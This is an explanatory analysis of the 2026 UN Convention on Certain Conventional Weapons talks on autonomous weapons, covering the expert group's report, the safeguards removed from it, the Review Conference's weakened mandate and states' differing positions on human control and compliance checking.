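In Geneva, states have argued mostly about what the rules should be and much less about how to check compliance. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, described the report's contents to a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

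The report says that complying with international law requires human judgement and control, and explains how people exercise them. Italy's delegate said they could do so "directly or indirectly", so people could exercise control by setting limits before launch, without looking at each target.

A stricter provision was removed on the final day. According to a Washington Post investigation, American and Russian diplomats pushed to remove several safeguards, including human review of targets identified by AI. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarised the investigation for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) gave a similar account. The changes were made in a closed session with the cameras off. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and smaller delegations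 struggled to keep up with the edits.

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final text also leaves out predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The July draft had included all four, and the ICRC had argued that they would help implement the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

Losing the word "predictability" may matter less than it seems, because the chair says the risk-reduction measures still require that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. In his summary, he includes measures on accountability but mentions no replacement for traceability, the ability to follow a strike back through the machine's steps to the people responsible. Without it, an armed force could hold a commander accountable in general terms but have no log showing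 why the drone chose the van.

The American position is a little awkward because, as 谭 notes, the Pentagon's 2023 directive contains several provisions resembling those that American diplomats wanted to remove. One possible explanation is that a government can revise its own directive, as the Pentagon is now doing, but could not change a treaty alone.

France's delegate listed "verification measures" among the report's contents. The chair's longer summary mentions no inspections by other states, so the phrase probably refers to each state's checks on its own weapons. The United States proposed voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law to these weapons, and India wanted a forum for comparing national practice. Such exchanges could spread good methods, but each state would still decide what to reveal.

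### What the Review Conference decided

The expert group could only make recommendations. The decision about a treaty fell to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later the number was 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 members, or about 55%. But the convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

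Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that a dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the first day of the conference. Most states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen supported finishing it within a year.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened. By Thursday evening, the text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday someone proposed a "framework protocol", though hardly anyone seemed to know what that was. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the mention of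 prohibitions and restrictions, and an hour and a half later both were gone.

The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist, the expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the agreement as watered down.

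The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the new mandate a "significant step forward", with some justification. The earlier mandate required only elements of a possible instrument, and the group now has to write the instrument itself. But Løvold is right that Russia and the United States can each still stop it from becoming binding. A text that every state agrees on may also not require records to be kept, since states have already failed once to agree on the word "traceability".

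### Why states disagree

Russia maintains that existing law already covers weapons that use AI, and sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It says the weapons have large advantages and could reduce the kind of harm the law of war is meant to prevent. According to the United Nations transcript, it accepts that people must control them but wants each state to choose how. Jurist reports that Russia also wants humanitarian concerns balanced against defence interests.

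Russia's argument about existing law is reasonable in that distinction and proportionality apply to every weapon, but it is a much weaker argument against checking. If each state chooses its own form of control and nobody else can see the records, other states have to trust its account.

The United States favours voluntary, non-binding norms. Its delegate told the September meeting that the experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The delegate suggested several more years of talks, with subgroups for legal and technical questions. These questions are real, and France raised some of them too. But states often settle such details while negotiating a treaty, so they aren't a reason to delay negotiations.

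Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. By the middle of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. Most governments at the conference argued that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Austria fears that a patchwork of national interpretations will undermine the law, and said in September that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing. Panama suggested limiting any such discussions to five days.

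Several states stood between the two camps. France was willing to negotiate but would accept any mandate that could win consensus. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument, perhaps with non-binding parts. China supported further rules through a mandate acceptable to all. India wanted the discussions to continue without stigmatising new technology, and stressed that countries face different security threats. Turkey opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

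The ICRC wants binding rules that go beyond existing law, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In its August working paper, it also warns that police forces could acquire such weapons, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals could acquire them too. The Jurist report quotes the ICRC as saying after the conference that it "regrets" the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations.

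Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, as states did with the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia says moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive. South Africa, which wants a treaty, also warned against moving it, because the CCW brings together states with different interests and military capabilities.

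Each route has a serious drawback for checking compliance. Within the CCW, any state that opposes inspections can keep them out of the text. A group of willing states could agree on sealed records and begin testing them fairly soon, but if Russia and the United States stayed out, their weapons would remain unchecked.
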